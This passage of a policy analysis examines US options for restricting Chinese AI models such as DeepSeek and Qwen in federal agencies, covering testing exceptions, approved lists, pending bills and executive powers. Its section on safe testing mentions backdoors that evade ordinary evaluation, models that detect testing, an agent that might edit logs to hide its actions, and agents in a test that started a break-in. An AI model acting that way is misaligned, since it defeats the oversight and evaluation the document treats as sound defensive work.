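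Neither result proves that the propaganda changed the models' weights. Many chatbots search the web before answering and can repeat a Pravda page they find without having trained on it. The leading American developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily check how much propaganda the filters let through. Whether the propaganda comes from search or training matters because an agency can block the sites from a chatbot's search tool in minutes but can't remove what a model learned in training.

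These examples weaken the claim that American models are safe, but they don't prove that origin is irrelevant, because a dishonest developer is much better placed than an outsider to plant something in a model. However, the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic shows that officials can exclude a company they distrust without a foreign-origin rule.

An origin rule also bars agencies from using some cheap models they could run themselves, and even the House Homeland Security Committee found no competitive American replacement. The loss is small for agencies satisfied with a closed American service, but larger for those that need to keep data on their own machines or fine-tune a model for an unusual task.

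### Testing, isolation and approved lists

Testing every model before use would hold DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude to the same standard and catch common faults that an origin rule would miss. The main difficulty is the amount of work, since CAISI published only a handful of evaluations of Chinese models in a year, and Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives.

Agencies would only need to test the models they wanted to use, but that would still take a lot of testing. Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat window doesn't certify how it will behave inside a particular agent. An agency with five models, four agent set-ups and quarterly updates would need 80 rounds of testing a year. It could test only the riskiest combinations or share results with other agencies, but passing the tests still wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

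Isolating a model protects data without requiring anyone to find a backdoor, but it doesn't prevent slanted summaries or flaws in code that someone later puts online. It also prevents an agent from reading live email or searching the web, which are often the reasons for using one.

The hardware needed to run a large model is also expensive. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has only 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so it can't hold the whole model without compression. Such servers typically cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is reasonable for the Treasury as a whole but not for a small office that uses a model a few times a week.

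With an approved list, an agency permits only specific versions of models for specific tasks. For downloaded weights, it can record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. Staff can then check that they are running the version the agency tested. For a hosted model, the agency has no file to check, so it needs a contractual promise instead. The agency can also require routers to use only listed models.

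Requiring security approval delays agencies' use of new models. FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, has often taken a year or more to approve a product, by which time an AI model may be well behind the best available. Requiring approval also favours large vendors that can afford the paperwork. An agency could reduce both problems by approving low-risk uses quickly and reserving the full review for AI agents with passwords or access to live systems.

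An approved list seems the best of these options for most agencies, with origin as one reason for closer review. An agency could refuse to use Chinese-run servers but approve a tested copy of Qwen for low-risk work. An approved list would require more judgment than a ban, and some agencies would make bad decisions.

An approved list would give vendors less reason than a total ban to hide which models they use. A company that admits to building on Qwen loses the sale under a ban, but may keep it by renaming the model and saying nothing. If the government used an approved list instead, the company could disclose the model, go through a longer review, and still win the contract.

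## Exceptions for benchmarking and vulnerability testing

Suppose the Department of Agriculture deletes its copy of DeepSeek, and its security staff then worry about the login page the department's programmer wrote with the model last spring. They could review the page line by line. They could also give DeepSeek a few hundred similar tasks, see which checks it tends to leave out, and look for those gaps first. But testing the model would mean putting it back on a government computer, which the DHS order forbids unless CISA grants an exception.

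### Why a government would run a model it has barred

Officials who want to restrict Chinese models depend on tests of those models. The House Homeland Security Committee argued that Chinese models no longer trail American ones by a safe margin in cybersecurity, based partly on NIST's finding on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which NIST could only get by running the model. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The assessments would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

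Private users are another reason to keep testing. American businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, so a flaw in the model can harm them even after every agency has deleted it. If CISA wanted to warn hospitals that the model writes insecure code in certain situations, it would first need to reproduce the fault. Testing can also help defenders recognize attacks. The tool used in the South Korean bank breaches reportedly relied on a DeepSeek model, and a security team could run the tool against a replica of its network to learn what traces it leaves.

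Research on backdoors takes longer than benchmarking and requires the model weights. The committee warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, a single round of benchmarks won't be enough, and researchers will need to keep copies of the models for months or years as detection methods improve.

A serious yearly review by DHS would repeat the early-2025 tests of DeepSeek's iPhone app on the current version, which would require someone to install the app. DHS gave reasons for its DeepSeek order, and a tester can check several of them. The earlier order against Acronis included no justification, according to Mondaq's *First FASC order could broadly impact ICT supply chains*.

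Private researchers could do some of this work, and CrowdStrike and Booz Allen already have. But they choose their own questions and often sell related services. They also usually lack access to American intelligence on China's targets, which would help a tester guess what might trigger a backdoor.

### The wording of the exceptions

The table compares four exceptions. Two come from existing bans on DeepSeek, and the third is in the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill with matching House and Senate versions. The fourth is in a December 2022 law that removed TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from government devices. The director of the White House budget office (OMB) set out the detailed rules for that exception in a memo to agencies, *No TikTok on Government Devices Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023).

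| | Section 1532 (Defense Department) | No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | DHS order (civilian agencies) | TikTok law and OMB's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | "scientifically valid research" | The same words | No separate ground reported | "security research" |
| Testing | "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security" | "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis" | No separate ground reported | Part of security research, which includes looking for vulnerabilities |
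| Security operations | Counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations | Counterterrorism and counterintelligence | Possible under "national interest" | National security and law enforcement |
| Essential work | "fulfilling mission critical functions" | "to avoid jeopardizing the performance of mission critical functions" | Harm to mission-critical functions can be a "compelling justification" | Not a ground, but any excepted use must be critical to the mission |
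| Who decides | Secretary of Defense | Head of the agency | CISA | Head of the agency, or someone the head appoints |
| Who is told | No notice required | OMB and two committees of Congress, in writing | CISA receives the request; no wider notice reported | OMB gets the number of exceptions, and the details if it asks |
| How long it lasts | No limit | No limit | No limit reported, but requests are due within 60 days | Up to one year, then renewal or termination |
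| Safeguards | Whatever steps the Secretary considers necessary | None stated | Any the agency offers in its request | Documented steps to keep the app away from sensitive data |

Section 1532's exception differs from the bill's mainly in requiring that testing be "needed for national security." An Air Force test of whether DeepSeek plants flaws in code would easily meet that condition, but a comparison of how cheaply several models sort invoices might not. The bill drops the condition, which makes sense for civilian agencies because many of their tests would have nothing to do with national security. The bill's exception would also matter less often, because the bill would require agencies only to consider excluding the listed models, not to exclude them.

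In both texts, "training" could mean training staff to recognise a Chinese model's faults or training another model on DeepSeek's answers. On the second reading, an office could use a testing waiver to build a derivative model and then put it into everyday use. Congress probably didn't intend that, but neither text rules it out.

The term "scientifically valid research" comes from a 2002 law on education research, which defines it broadly enough to include basic and applied research with a sound design. An afternoon spent by a security analyst trying to break a model might not meet that standard, but the analyst could rely on the exception for testing instead.

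The exceptions for mission-critical functions cover uses other than testing. An office could use one to keep DeepSeek in a working system, and section 1532 doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Congress. The bill's wording seems slightly stricter, because an agency would have to show that its work would be in jeopardy without the model. Section 6604 gives intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon separate exceptions for research and national security, but the practical terms depend on standards written by the Director of National Intelligence.

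Bot Mutiny reports that a request under the DHS order must give a "compelling justification" and any alternative ways of reducing the risk. The Department of Energy's *Information Security and Supply Chain Security* (2025) reproduces purchasing rules under which national interest considerations can include "national security reviews". That phrase probably refers to reviews of foreign investments, not model testing, because it appears beside "national security investigations" and "national security agreements", terms that officials normally use when they examine such investments. A testing office would therefore do better to rely on the national interest in general.

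### The 60-day window

Bot Mutiny's account of the order mentions no standing exception for testing, so an agency that wants to test DeepSeek apparently has to ask CISA for an exception. Agencies had to apply within 60 days of the order's "issuance". The deadline was 22 September if the 60 days ran from the order's listed date, or is 19 December 2026 if they ran from publication. The word "issuance" fits the first reading better.

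A short deadline is reasonable for a system that already contains DeepSeek, because the agency knows what it has and can work out how long a replacement will take. It is a poor fit for testing, because DeepSeek will keep releasing models and an agency could not describe a test of next year's model in a request sent by September.

Agencies may be able to request exceptions after DHS's 60-day deadline. The regulation on these orders, reproduced in FindLaw's *Executive agency compliance with exclusion and removal orders*, lets an agency ask for an exception for "specific actions" and sets no time limit. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Waivers* section also lets it ask for a whole class of purchases. An agency could argue that the deadline was meant for the first round of removals and didn't end its right to ask later. CISA could equally reply that the order sets its own terms. Neither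 argument seems to have been tested in public, and Bot Mutiny's account gives no date by which CISA must answer a request.

The same regulation forbids agencies from publishing an exclusion order without the Federal Acquisition Security Council's approval. This may explain part of the delay before October. It also meant that outside researchers who work with agencies had little chance to learn of the order and ask their federal partners to apply in time.

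### Whether CAISI needed an exception

CAISI probably needed an exception to keep running DeepSeek's models on its own systems, because its parent, the Commerce Department, is a civilian agency. The reported terms of the order don't distinguish between model weights in a test laboratory and those in an office tool. Renting a cloud server might not avoid the restriction, because federal security rules generally treat a system that a contractor runs for an agency as the agency's responsibility.

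President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department's CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. That instruction doesn't automatically lift an order restricting a model's purchase, but it would be a strong "compelling justification" for an exception. Commerce also has a seat on the council that recommends these orders, so it probably knew about this one early enough to apply for one.

No public information shows whether CAISI asked for or received an exception, and the indirect evidence is mixed. CAISI published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek months after Commerce had banned the company's models from government devices, so either the department allowed testing or its ban never covered laboratory servers. But CAISI last published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model in May 2026, before the order, and DeepSeek has since released V4.1 Flash. The order may have stopped CAISI's work on DeepSeek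 models, or CAISI may just as easily have been busy with GLM-5.3.

CAISI can test GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's models without asking CISA, because the order doesn't name their developers. So the government may now find it harder to test models from the one Chinese company it has banned than models from other Chinese companies. If DHS issued similar orders against Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot without a testing exception, CAISI would need permission for most of its public work on Chinese models.

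CAISI has a few ways to continue testing without an exception. The DHS order doesn't apply to national security systems, so CAISI could work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a classified network. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so section 1532 would apply and the Secretary of Defense would have to grant a waiver. The public would also see less of the results. CAISI could instead rely on the UK AI Security Institute, which isn't subject to US orders and has already tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. Britain would then decide which DeepSeek models to test and when.

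### Contractors and national laboratories

Under the purchasing rules, only agencies can request exceptions, not contractors. If a bidder discloses a barred product, the contracting officer can either seek a waiver or choose a bidder that doesn't need one. That choice is sensible for most purchases, but every serious bidder on a contract to test DeepSeek would need a waiver. The officer also can't award a contract that depends on a waiver until written approval arrives.

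It isn't clear which activities need a waiver. When the Acronis order appeared, the National Law Review warned that contractors were "left to speculate" about what counted as prohibited use. Suppose an agency enforces a ban on DeepSeek by hiring an auditor to check whether a vendor's chatbot is a renamed copy of it. The most reliable method is to compare the two sets of weights, so the auditor needs a copy of DeepSeek's. This doesn't require running the model, but it might still count as using a barred product.

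Contracts signed before July may have more time. The text the Energy Department reproduces allows up to six months to add a new order to an existing contract, starting when the agency decides the contract needs it. This could let a test project finish, but a project can't plan far ahead if it depends on slow paperwork.

The ban covers contract work, so a company can still test DeepSeek at its own expense on its own machines and publish what it finds. University researchers with federal grants also have more freedom than contractors, because the purchasing rules don't apply to grants. An agency that needs outside testing could award a grant, although it would have less control over the questions and timing.

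Most of the national laboratories are in the same position as other contractors, because contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. Contracts awarded by civilian agencies fall under DHS orders unless the responsible office instructs otherwise, so a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would probably need an exception to run DeepSeek on an ordinary research computer. The DHS order wouldn't require one for a classified weapons network, because that is a national security system. Although such a network is a poor place for a model that might have a backdoor, running DeepSeek there would be legally easier than running it on the research computer.

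If another agency pays for the laboratory's work through an interagency purchase, the paying agency decides which orders apply. Laboratories that work directly for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, fall under section 1532 instead. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban for contractors on the same four grounds as for the department itself, so the Pentagon has a clearer route to outside testing than civilian agencies do.

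### Conditions for a safe test

The precautions depend on whether the tester is studying the weights or DeepSeek's own service. To test the weights, a tester can download the files on one machine, inspect any accompanying code, record a hash of each file, and move everything to a machine with no internet access. The test machine should hold no agency data and no password that works anywhere else. When the test ends, staff can wipe the machine and keep only the logs and the original files.

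Testers can give an agent an imitation office to act on, with invented staff, emails and documents, as CAISI did for its hijacking tests. They can also plant fake passwords that open nothing and log any attempt to use them. The logs must be kept where the agent can't edit them, or it could hide what it did. The break-in at Hugging Face started with OpenAI's agents in a test, so testers should apply these limits to American agents as well.

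Isolation makes some tests less informative. A backdoor that activates only on a real government network may not activate on a simulated one, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. More realistic synthetic data would help with both problems. Copying real records into the laboratory would help more, but it would remove much of the protection that isolation provides. A better compromise is to use old material that the agency has already published, such as open-source government code.

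The app and the API are harder to test safely because every prompt goes to DeepSeek. A tester needs a separate phone or computer, an account that reveals nothing about the agency, an internet connection outside the agency's network, and prompts written for the test. Even then, DeepSeek might guess who is asking and give the tester different answers from everyone else. Paying for the API would also fall under the order's ban on buying from DeepSeek, which is separate from its ban on installing DeepSeek's products.

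Keeping a machine off an agency's network doesn't by itself make a test lawful. *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), addressed a similar question about TikTok. IRS communications staff had 23 phones for monitoring social media, which the IRS treated as "unmanaged" because they never connected to its network. TIGTA concluded that the phones still needed either a documented exception or a block on TikTok, and the IRS blocked the app.

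The Pentagon may soon have better testing facilities than most civilian agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1534 of the same defence act creates a task force to build isolated computing environments for AI, with standard requirements across the department. Section 1533 creates a team to write testing procedures and security requirements for AI models. A waiver could require testers to use these environments and follow the team's procedures and requirements, although Congress didn't write either section specifically for Chinese models.

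### When an exception is too broad or too narrow

A testing exception can turn into ordinary use without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an Air Force office might get a waiver to evaluate DeepSeek on maintenance reports. The office could start with ten invented reports, move to real ones because the results are more useful, and then give 200 staff access to get their comments. A year later, it would depend on the model. Section 1532 sets no end date for the waiver and leaves it to the Secretary to decide whether to set one.

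OMB's TikTok rules are a good model for preventing this. They ban agency-wide exceptions, tie each exception to a specific programme, and require a new decision after a year. The Department of Agriculture used much the same limits in its own TikTok notice. A rule for AI models would also need to bar anyone from using a tested model's output in the agency's real work, because a model under test may write a usable report, whereas watching TikTok doesn't produce anything an agency would want to keep.

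The same TIGTA inspectors found that more than 2,800 phones and tablets used by IRS criminal investigators could still reach TikTok's website, as could about 900 employees through their computers. The law had an exception for law enforcement, but by August 2023 the investigators hadn't asked for it. The IRS also rejected the recommendation to block the site on the phones and tablets. TIGTA measured access rather than use, so most of the employees may never have opened TikTok. Still, the investigators kept their access without an exception, so stricter wording alone would not have stopped them. An inspection uncovered this problem, but without a reporting requirement, a similar one at the Pentagon could last for years.

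The opposite worry, that narrow exceptions will stop useful research, seems more pressing for civilian agencies now. If CISA took 30 days to approve each test, CAISI could not publish results within 72 hours of a model's release, which the Center for a New American Security wants it to do. Testers also need access to old and new models at once, for example to study whether a flaw has carried over from one DeepSeek version to the next. An exception limited to one model and one test would rule out much of this work or make it very slow.

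A useful exception would therefore limit the purpose, the people and the machines, but cover a broad range of models. CISA could let a named CAISI team run any DeepSeek model on a listed set of isolated machines for a year, then review the arrangement. The regulation's phrase "specific actions" seems broad enough to allow this. Whether Section 1532 allows it is less certain because the Secretary must act "on a case-by-case basis", but nothing in its text prevents a whole testing programme from counting as one case.

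It is harder to say who should approve such programmes. An agency head knows the work and can decide quickly, but may be too lenient with the agency's own staff. CISA is more detached and can apply one standard to all 102 agencies, but could become a bottleneck. The No Adversarial AI Act leaves the decision with the agency and requires written notice to OMB and Congress. That is probably better for testing, as long as someone there reads the notices. CISA's approval is worth the delay when an agency asks to keep a barred model in a working system, because the agency then has more to gain from a lenient decision.

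## Prospects for a general statute or executive order

The No Adversarial AI Act is the main government-wide proposal in Congress on Chinese and Russian models. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025 only tells agencies to "review and consider" excluding listed AI, so an agency could comply by considering exclusion and then keeping its model. Press coverage, including SecurityWeek's headline about blocking Chinese AI, made the bill sound like a ban.

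### The list and its deadlines

The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which also handles orders against individual suppliers, would have 60 days from enactment to list any AI that a foreign adversary produced or developed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would have 180 days to publish the list, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. Agencies would have 90 days to finish their reviews.

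Under these deadlines, a company selling a chatbot built on Qwen could face exclusion months before it could check the list behind the decision. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the council would finish its list by 30 April and agencies would finish their reviews by 30 May, but the public might not see the list until 28 August. The bill also sets no deadline for agencies to consider models that the council adds later, although Chinese developers release new ones frequently.

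It is unclear what an entry on the list would look like. "Any artificial intelligence" could mean listing every version of every model, which would be unworkable for a family with as many derivatives as Qwen. The council would probably list developers or model families instead, and would have to decide for itself which versions and derivatives each entry covered.

To get a model off the list, its owner would have to certify, with evidence, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it. The council could remove the model only if it agreed, and even then removal would be optional, because the bill uses the word "may". An American start-up could use this process if the council had listed its model by mistake. Alibaba could not get a model removed by fixing a security flaw, because the list depends entirely on origin. The bill gives owners no right to a warning before the council lists their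 models, whereas a supplier facing a FASCSA order gets 30 days to respond.

An agency that wanted to keep a model could rely on the bill's plain words, which only require it to "consider" exclusion and removal. In section 1532, by contrast, Congress ordered a removal outright. A lawyer could argue that the bill implies a stronger duty, because its exceptions for research, testing and essential work would be pointless if agencies were free to keep any model they liked. The sponsors probably expected exclusion to be the normal result. Replacing "review and consider for exclusion and removal" with "exclude and remove" would fix most of the problem.

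The bill also relies on a power designed for purchasing. Under section 4713 of the federal contracting code, an agency head can exclude a risky supplier if the agency's purchasing and technology chiefs recommend it and the agency head finds that milder measures aren't reasonably available. This power may not help with model weights that someone downloaded for free, though the agency could still delete those under its ordinary security rules.

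Even a list without a ban would change what agencies buy. A contracting officer choosing between two chatbots has little reason to pick the one that contains a listed model and have to defend the choice to Congress. The bill might come close to banning commercial products that contain listed models, while barely affecting a research office that runs free model weights on its own server.

### What happens when this Congress ends

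Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Senate bill, S. 2177. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, introduced the matching House bill, H.R. 4142. Neither bill seems to have reached a floor vote.

Both bills expire on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless Congress first passes them or includes their text in another law. Supporters can reintroduce the same text the next day, but the bills will get new numbers and start again in committee. They will also need new Democratic sponsors, because Peters is retiring and Krishnamoorthi gave up his House seat to run for the Senate. Starting over would be a minor setback, since members of the new Congress can use the House committees' November report to argue for a stronger bill.

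The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in February 2025, is narrower. It would give OMB 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek's app and any successor from agency devices, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The DHS order has made most of it redundant. The bill's remaining advantage is that only Congress could repeal it once enacted, while a later Homeland Security secretary could rescind the order. The bill doesn't cover Qwen, Kimi or any Russian model, and it expires on the same day as the others.

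### The defence bill for 2027

A general ban has a better chance of passing as part of a larger bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the defence act is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, and that the 2026 version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. They expected few other opportunities in an election year.

Krishnamoorthi tried this route in 2025 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, which would have added the same list of foreign AI to that year's defence bill under the heading "Prohibition on adversarial AI". The final law contained the DeepSeek provisions instead. This is only weak evidence that Congress opposed a general rule, since members propose hundreds of amendments to the bill and many never get a vote.

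China was again a major theme in the drafts for fiscal year 2027. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) listed AI, Taiwan and supply chains among the main subjects of the House and Senate proposals. But the AI provisions that the committees publicised were mostly about the Pentagon's own use of AI. The House cyber subcommittee's draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for putting new models on Pentagon platforms quickly, but it included no ban on foreign models. A summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee lists security standards for AI agents and rules for autonomous weapons, but no ban on foreign models either.

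The Senate committee was willing to ban other Chinese products. The section headings in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) include prohibitions on buying modems, routers and televisions from Chinese-controlled companies, and on using Chinese-made optical fibre. The committee did not include a similar ban on Chinese AI models, possibly because it saw less need for a new law when section 1532 already lets the Secretary of Defense act against other Chinese AI companies.

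Two of the Senate sections would change the rules on Chinese military companies. The changes do not mention AI but could still affect it, because the Secretary's power under section 1532 extends to any AI company on the Pentagon's list.

The most relevant House proposal concerned disclosure. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes an amendment by Nick Begich of Alaska that would give operationally critical contractors 72 hours to report any hardware, software or firmware on covered networks that Chinese entities made or were "linked to". The House adopted it by voice vote as part of a large package. If "software" includes model weights, a contractor that found a renamed copy of Qwen would have three days to tell the Pentagon. This would give officials information they badly lack, but the 72 hours would begin only when the contractor discovered the model, so a company that never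 checked would not have to report anything.

The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate did not pass its own version that month, and on 23 July it withdrew a motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50, 2026).

The negotiated text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, lists no ban on foreign AI models in its titles on weapons procurement and research. The closest provision in those titles is a pilot programme for automated tools that monitor the security of data in AI systems. The bill may still contain a ban elsewhere, because Congress would more naturally put one among the cyber, purchasing or intelligence provisions, as it did with DeepSeek.

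Negotiators can also drop AI provisions at the last moment. MeriTalk reported that in 2025 they left out a proposal to override state AI laws, although President Trump and leading congressional Republicans supported it. A foreign-model ban has less organised opposition than that proposal did, but it would compete for the same limited time.

Congress also has a reason to wait. Last year's defence act gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year within the department. The assessments could support a rule based on how a model performs instead of where it comes from, but they would provide little information about systems below that threshold, such as Qwen running in a twelve-person office.

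### How the government banned Kaspersky

The removal of Kaspersky's antivirus software is the best guide to how such a ban develops. In September 2017 DHS ordered civilian agencies to find Kaspersky products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and start removing them after 90. DHS cited the wide access that antivirus software has to a computer's files, Kaspersky's alleged ties to Russian officials, and Russian laws that could force the company to help the intelligence services. Officials later told Congress that about 15 percent of the agencies that reported had found some trace of the software.

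Congress followed within three months. The defence act signed in December 2017 barred the entire government, including the Pentagon, from using anything that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". The prohibition took effect on 1 October 2018.

Kaspersky challenged both measures in court. Its main argument against the statute was that it was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In November 2018 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. The judges found that Congress had acted to protect government networks, and that losing the government as a customer was not punishment in the constitutional sense. They didn't decide whether the DHS directive was lawful, because the statute would have kept Kaspersky's software out even if they had struck the directive down.

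The whole sequence took less than fifteen months, and the government won without publishing proof that Kaspersky had spied for Russia. The lack of a documented backdoor in a Chinese model is therefore an important policy objection to a ban, but probably not a legal obstacle. A law covering all AI from four countries would also look less like punishment than the Kaspersky law, which named a specific company.

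The precedent is less helpful on enforcement. An agency can find antivirus software with an ordinary inventory because the software usually appears under its maker's name, but it can't find a renamed derivative of Qwen that way. If Congress reused the phrase "in whole or in part" for AI, the restriction would probably also cover Anysphere's Composer 2 and Nvidia's models built on Qwen, and agencies would have to trace the ancestry of nearly every model they bought.

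Huawei may be a better comparison for products that are deeply embedded in other companies' systems. A 2018 law banned agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies, starting in 2019. Starting in 2020, it also banned agencies from contracting with companies that used the equipment in important parts of their own systems, even if they didn't use it for government work. Huawei sued and lost in a federal court in Texas in 2020. A similar law for AI would go much further than section 1532, since an aircraft maker could lose its Air Force contracts for using DeepSeek to answer questions from airlines.

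### What the president could do without Congress

The administration could issue more FASCSA orders, which are legally solid but slow because officials have to handle each supplier separately. The DeepSeek order came ten months after the first. At that rate, covering the other five companies in September's distillation advisory would take more than four years, although two orders are a poor basis for a forecast and officials could prepare several cases at once.

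DHS could move faster with a security directive like the one it used against Kaspersky, because it can issue these to civilian agencies without a recommendation from the council. A directive could plausibly cover a whole category of software, but it doesn't bind the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies and generally doesn't apply to contractors' own systems. The limit on contractors' systems may be why DHS chose a FASCSA order for DeepSeek.

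An executive order could cover almost every agency at once. President Biden's March 2023 order on commercial spyware is a useful model. It barred defence, intelligence and civilian agencies from operational use of spyware that posed significant security risks or that foreign governments had used for repression. It covered a category of software instead of naming vendors, and it exempted testing and research. An order on AI could copy these features, including the exemption, which civilian testers of DeepSeek now seem to lack.

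The president's authority is weaker when an order regulates how contractors run their businesses. Federal law lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency, but several courts blocked Biden's 2021 vaccine requirement for contractors because they thought it exceeded that power. A rule about which AI contractors may use to process government data is much closer to ordinary purchasing, so it would be less legally risky than a rule about the AI they use for private customers.

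Trump's orders on AI in June 2026 did not impose a general ban. One of them set up classified testing of models' hacking ability, which could presumably include Chinese models but doesn't remove any from agency computers. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a separate memorandum of 5 June directed defence and intelligence officials to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Since the most advanced models are American, the memorandum gives those agencies another reason to avoid Chinese ones. DHS would have had little need for its own order in July if either measure had barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

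OMB can also steer purchases through memoranda. In April 2025 it told agencies to use AI developed and produced in the United States as much as the law allows. A December 2025 memo carried out a Trump order requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A model that repeats the Chinese Communist Party's account of Taiwan would have trouble meeting that standard. But the memos don't ban Chinese or Russian models outright, and they don't cover national security systems.

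The first draft of GSA's contract clause, published in March 2026, went further and would have required contractors to use only "American AI systems". GSA softened this requirement in June and did not return to a flat ban in the final clause, which suggests that a simple rule is hard to keep once companies have to work out what is inside their products. GSA could tighten the clause again without Congress, but it would still cover only AI that agencies buy.

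The Commerce Department has the broadest power. A May 2019 executive order lets it prohibit transactions involving information technology from companies that foreign adversaries own, control or direct. Commerce used this power in June 2024 to stop Kaspersky from selling software to anyone in the United States, almost seven years after DHS had removed its software from agencies. A similar decision against DeepSeek would apply to private users as well as the government, so it would go much further than keeping its models off agencies' computers.

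It would also be the easiest of these measures to challenge in court. It would rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects the exchange of "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A company could argue that published weights are informational materials. The government would reply that weights are working software, closer to an antivirus program than to a book. No court seems to have settled the question.

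| Route | Speed | Reach | Durability | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Months to years, plus any phase-in | All agencies, and contractors if Congress includes them | High; only Congress can repeal it | Low, judging by Kaspersky and Huawei |
| More FASCSA orders | Months for each supplier | One supplier at a time, including contractors' products | Moderate; officials review each order yearly | Low to moderate |
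| DHS security directive | Weeks | Civilian agencies' systems | Low to moderate | Low |
| Executive order | Immediate for agencies, slower for contracts | Nearly all agencies | Low; the next president can revoke it | Low for agencies, higher for contractors' private work |
| OMB memorandum | Weeks to months | Mainly civilian purchasing | Low | Low |
| Commerce Department ban | Months to years | The whole country | Moderate | Highest |
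| GSA contract clause | Months | AI bought under contracts that contain it | Low to moderate | Low |

An executive order followed by a statute would combine the advantages of both. The president could cover all agencies immediately, with an exemption for testing, and Congress could then settle the harder questions about derivative models and contractors. The government restricted Kaspersky software in roughly this way, first by directive and then by a statute that also helped the directive survive a court challenge.

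A statute still depends on the president to enforce it. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while negotiating a sale. An administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could likewise delay enforcing an AI ban, or grant generous exceptions.

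### Distillation and relations with Beijing

The three security agencies strengthened the political case for a wider ban in their September advisory on distillation by accusing six Chinese companies instead of one. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

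The argument that the government shouldn't reward companies that copy American products has obvious appeal to members of Congress. Copying also raises a security concern, since a copied model may pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards, but an agency can test a model's safeguards directly, whatever it was trained on. Barring agencies from using the copies wouldn't stop distillation, because it happens through American companies' own services. Those companies can detect and close suspicious accounts whether or not agencies use the copies.

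Diplomacy has worked against a general ban, because restrictions on Chinese technology companies have become negotiable in trade talks with China. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, they agreed on a truce in their trade dispute. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended its newest controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

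The administration's decisions in 2026, including the Pentagon's reversals on Alibaba, have been inconsistent. Officials reportedly decided in June not to blacklist DeepSeek, yet DHS issued its order against the company in July. These two decisions may be compatible. Removing DeepSeek from government computers costs the company almost nothing, since it had no publicly known federal business, while wider sanctions could have damaged both the company and the truce.

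China answered the DeepSeek order with only a complaint, which suggests that a ban limited to federal agencies is among the anti-China measures least likely to provoke retaliation. A general ban would be more provocative because it would label every Chinese developer a security risk, and other governments might copy it. But Beijing has long campaigned to replace foreign software in its own government offices, so objecting too strongly would be awkward.

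American businesses are divided. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition for federal contracts, while Nvidia and companies that build on Chinese weights would lose a cheap source of models. The House committees' own finding that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative is probably the best argument for phasing in a ban slowly. It is a weaker argument against having a ban at all, because most agencies can buy a closed American model.

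Few members of Congress have much to gain from defending the use of Chinese AI on government computers. The closest precedent is the TikTok device ban, which the Senate passed without a recorded vote in mid-December 2022 and which became law in a spending bill about two weeks later. But that law concerned a single app, and a general AI law would have to define what counts as a Chinese model, which is much harder.

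The current approach will therefore most likely continue in 2027, with orders against one or two other Chinese companies, Pentagon guidance under section 1532, and stricter contract terms. A mandatory statute covering Chinese and Russian models at all agencies has perhaps a one-in-four chance of becoming law that year. A law closer to the current bill, with a public list and a duty to consider exclusion, would be easier to pass. Either law would probably cover Russian models with almost no debate, since they have few American customers.

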